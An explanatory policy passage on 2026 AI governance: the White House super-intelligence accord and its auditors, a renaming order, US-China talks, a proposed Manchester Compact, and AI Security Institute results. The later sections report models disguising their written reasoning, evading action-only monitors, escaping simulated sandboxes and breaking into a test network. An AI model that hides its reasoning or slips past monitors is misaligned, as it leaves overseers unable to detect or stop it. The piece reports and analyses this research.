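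Vance had not changed his mind about regulation. On 29 September, he praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. These were mostly the leading companies. In Paris he had asked whom safety rules benefit, and the agreement announced that day raises the same question, because its signatories are to meet regularly to set standards for AI safety. The agreement also mentions that the measures may one day become law, in which case smaller competitors might have to obey rules written by their largest rivals.

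### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is about a page long without the signatures. Trump signed it on 29 September with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI. It asks companies that train and release frontier models to set up four layers of control. The accord had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with officials on 3 December, and the White House published them that evening. The table combines Mascellino's description of the layers with the dates in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

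| Layer | Its task | Date agreed on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks | Publish a plan and timetable by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
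| External auditor | Assess the controls independently | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the others and make sure problems are fixed | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirement. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Before the text came out, Gold and Talcott (2026), in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, had already asked how anyone would enforce it. The December dates do not answer that question. The most important date is missing because, as Stan points out, the accord does not set a deadline for auditors to finish their work. A company could fully keep its promise by hiring an auditor on 31 December, even if the audit produced no findings about its models for a long time.

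Companies will hire these auditors themselves, but that is not a fatal weakness, since they also pay for their own financial audits. However, the law sets what a financial auditor must examine and punishes auditors who approve false accounts. An AI auditor under the accord has no legally required scope to protect it and faces no legal penalty for approving a false report. A company unhappy with a critical report could look for a more lenient auditor the following year.

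Voluntary promises with dates can still have some effect, as the Seoul commitments did. From January 2027, journalists and campaigners can ask each of the six companies who its auditor is.

The accord is weaker than the Seoul commitments in some respects and stronger in others. The Seoul companies came from several countries, while all six in Washington are American, and Microsoft and Amazon are not among them. Mascellino's summary of the accord mentions no thresholds like Seoul's and no promise to stop developing a model that is too risky. But the accord calls for an outside auditor and a board committee, which the Seoul text did not require. Both could make it harder for executives to ignore warnings from their own staff.

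The accord's content is a larger change for this administration than its legal form. Under the accord, companies should monitor the alignment of their models and ensure they do not hack or access systems in unintended ways. These terms address a modest version of the risk of losing control of AI, which Vance and Lutnick both left out in 2025. Lutnick worried about hidden behaviour only in foreign systems, whereas Trump's accord is about American ones.

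The White House also started using the word "safety" again. In a December statement, it said the new teams and auditors were there "to monitor model safety", according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Kratsios attended the meeting, ten months after he criticised other countries for concentrating on safety. The White House task force that met the companies formally adopted its charter in October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, so the administration still organises this work as a matter of national security.

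The people involved disagreed about how much the accord had achieved. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that it was only "a start". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to the president's leadership. Vance had presented safety as an obstacle to the industry in Paris, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang, sitting beside the president, described it as a condition of success: "Safety is how trust is earned."

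### From "artificial" to "super" intelligence

Trump signed a second document on 29 September, an executive order called *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It requires federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI". The order was binding, unlike the first document, which left the companies free to abandon their promises on auditors.

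Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, explains that Trump's order for US agencies to call AI "super intelligence" leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. But the new term makes work harder for people who have to match their organisations' rules to the government's. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition and asked Congress to put the new term into law.

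Superintelligence ordinarily means a system that is better than the best human minds at nearly everything. Researchers who worry about loss of control mostly have such systems in mind. If officials use the same word for a program that sorts tax forms, they will find it harder to discuss the extreme case separately. It might also be unclear whether an agreement on "super intelligence" covers only machines more capable than any person or every chatbot in the country.

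Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reported in December that some agencies still used "AI", although Trump had called people who refused the new term "the enemy". On 4 December, Trump said he preferred the new term because the technology was "not artificial, it's super". He added that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that", but did not say how. Giella also quoted Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, which signed the accord. Wang found it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improved itself without constraints, and urged leaders not to allow a "handover" of society to it.

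### Talks between Trump and Xi

The United States began discussing AI risk with China in the same months. After a summit in September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI risk again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but did not explain what these would be. According to the Chinese account, AI should remain "always under human control". Catherine Thorbecke describes both accounts in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

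The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement from the talks included this agreement, so neither country is known to have accepted a new obligation, and each can describe the conversation as it likes. The incident channel is more concrete, if the two governments use it. A message that a model has escaped from a test or attacked a power grid by mistake could keep the other side from treating an accident as an act of war.

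"Human control" can also refer to different problems. Bessent was talking about who makes a decision, such as whether an officer must approve a strike. Loss of control concerns the system itself, regardless of who gives the orders. An army could require an officer to approve every strike and still rely on software it did not fully understand.

Even so, the talks are relevant to Vance's worry in 2025 that China would carry on if the United States paused. A joint agreement would reduce that danger if each side could check what the other was doing. Trump's talks with Xi at least made such an agreement a subject for the two leaders. The talks were also consistent with Kratsios's speech in New Delhi, since a deal between two countries is not the global governance he had rejected.

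### Burnham's "Manchester Compact"

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, was more explicit than Trump about the danger. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), a statement from the Prime Minister's Office on 30 November, he called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that the world might be close to a tipping point at which AI could improve itself without human direction. Loss of control was the main subject of his appeal, though the press release announcing the AI Security Institute's new name had not mentioned it.

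Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. Burnham wants to use it to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. The first three would address gaps in earlier agreements. The Paris statement included no request to disclose incidents, and the New Delhi declaration relied on industry-led measures. The compact is still a proposal, and it would need the support of both the United States and China to have much effect.

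He will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI. Companies in Britain still have no new duties. A parliamentary committee called for a British AI bill in September, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That order has some merit, because developers work across borders and rules in one medium-sized country may have little effect on them. But negotiations can take years, and Britain could make its own testing agreements compulsory without an international agreement, as Peter Kyle promised just before the Paris summit.

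### What the AI Security Institute found in December

By December 2026, Britain's institute had gone almost two years without "safety" in its name, and its work that month covered both subjects officials had chosen for Bletchley. On 1 December it reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed attempt. This was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. But no model had beaten even the institute's small test network before April.

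In the same month, the institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which is about loss of control. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can have another program check it for signs that a model is planning something it should not do. This works only if the model does its important thinking in writing and does not disguise it. The institute found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to.

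If the written reasoning stops being useful, a monitor has to judge a model by its actions. The institute also tested this kind of monitoring by telling models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments meant to contain them. Recent models were more likely than earlier ones to get past a monitor that could see only their actions, so both methods of oversight are getting weaker. The institute concluded that other methods could not yet fully replace visible reasoning.

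These tests measured ability. The researchers told the models to escape, so the results are weak evidence of whether a model would try unprompted. They are relevant to that summer's incidents, because a developer has to notice that a model has left its test environment before stopping it. They also matter for the White House accord, under which auditors must judge whether a company's monitoring works. An auditor who relied on a model's written reasoning might approve controls that were already failing.

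The institute has no power to make a developer act on any of this, and it had none when it was founded as the AI Safety Institute. It also continued to work on one of its main subjects after its name changed.

### Plans for Geneva

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host the following one in 2028. Switzerland's choice of programme will matter, as France's did in Paris, but the summit's name does not yet indicate what direction the hosts will take. Earlier names included "Safety", "Action" and "Impact", while the Geneva meeting is listed only as the "AI Summit".

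The proposals for severe-risk thresholds are still outstanding from Seoul. They were missing in Paris and are also absent from the New Delhi declaration. Geneva would be a natural place to take them up again, with the countries that have had the least say so far. But if Burnham's plan goes ahead, governments will also discuss human control of AI that year in the G20, a smaller group that includes the United States and China but not Switzerland.
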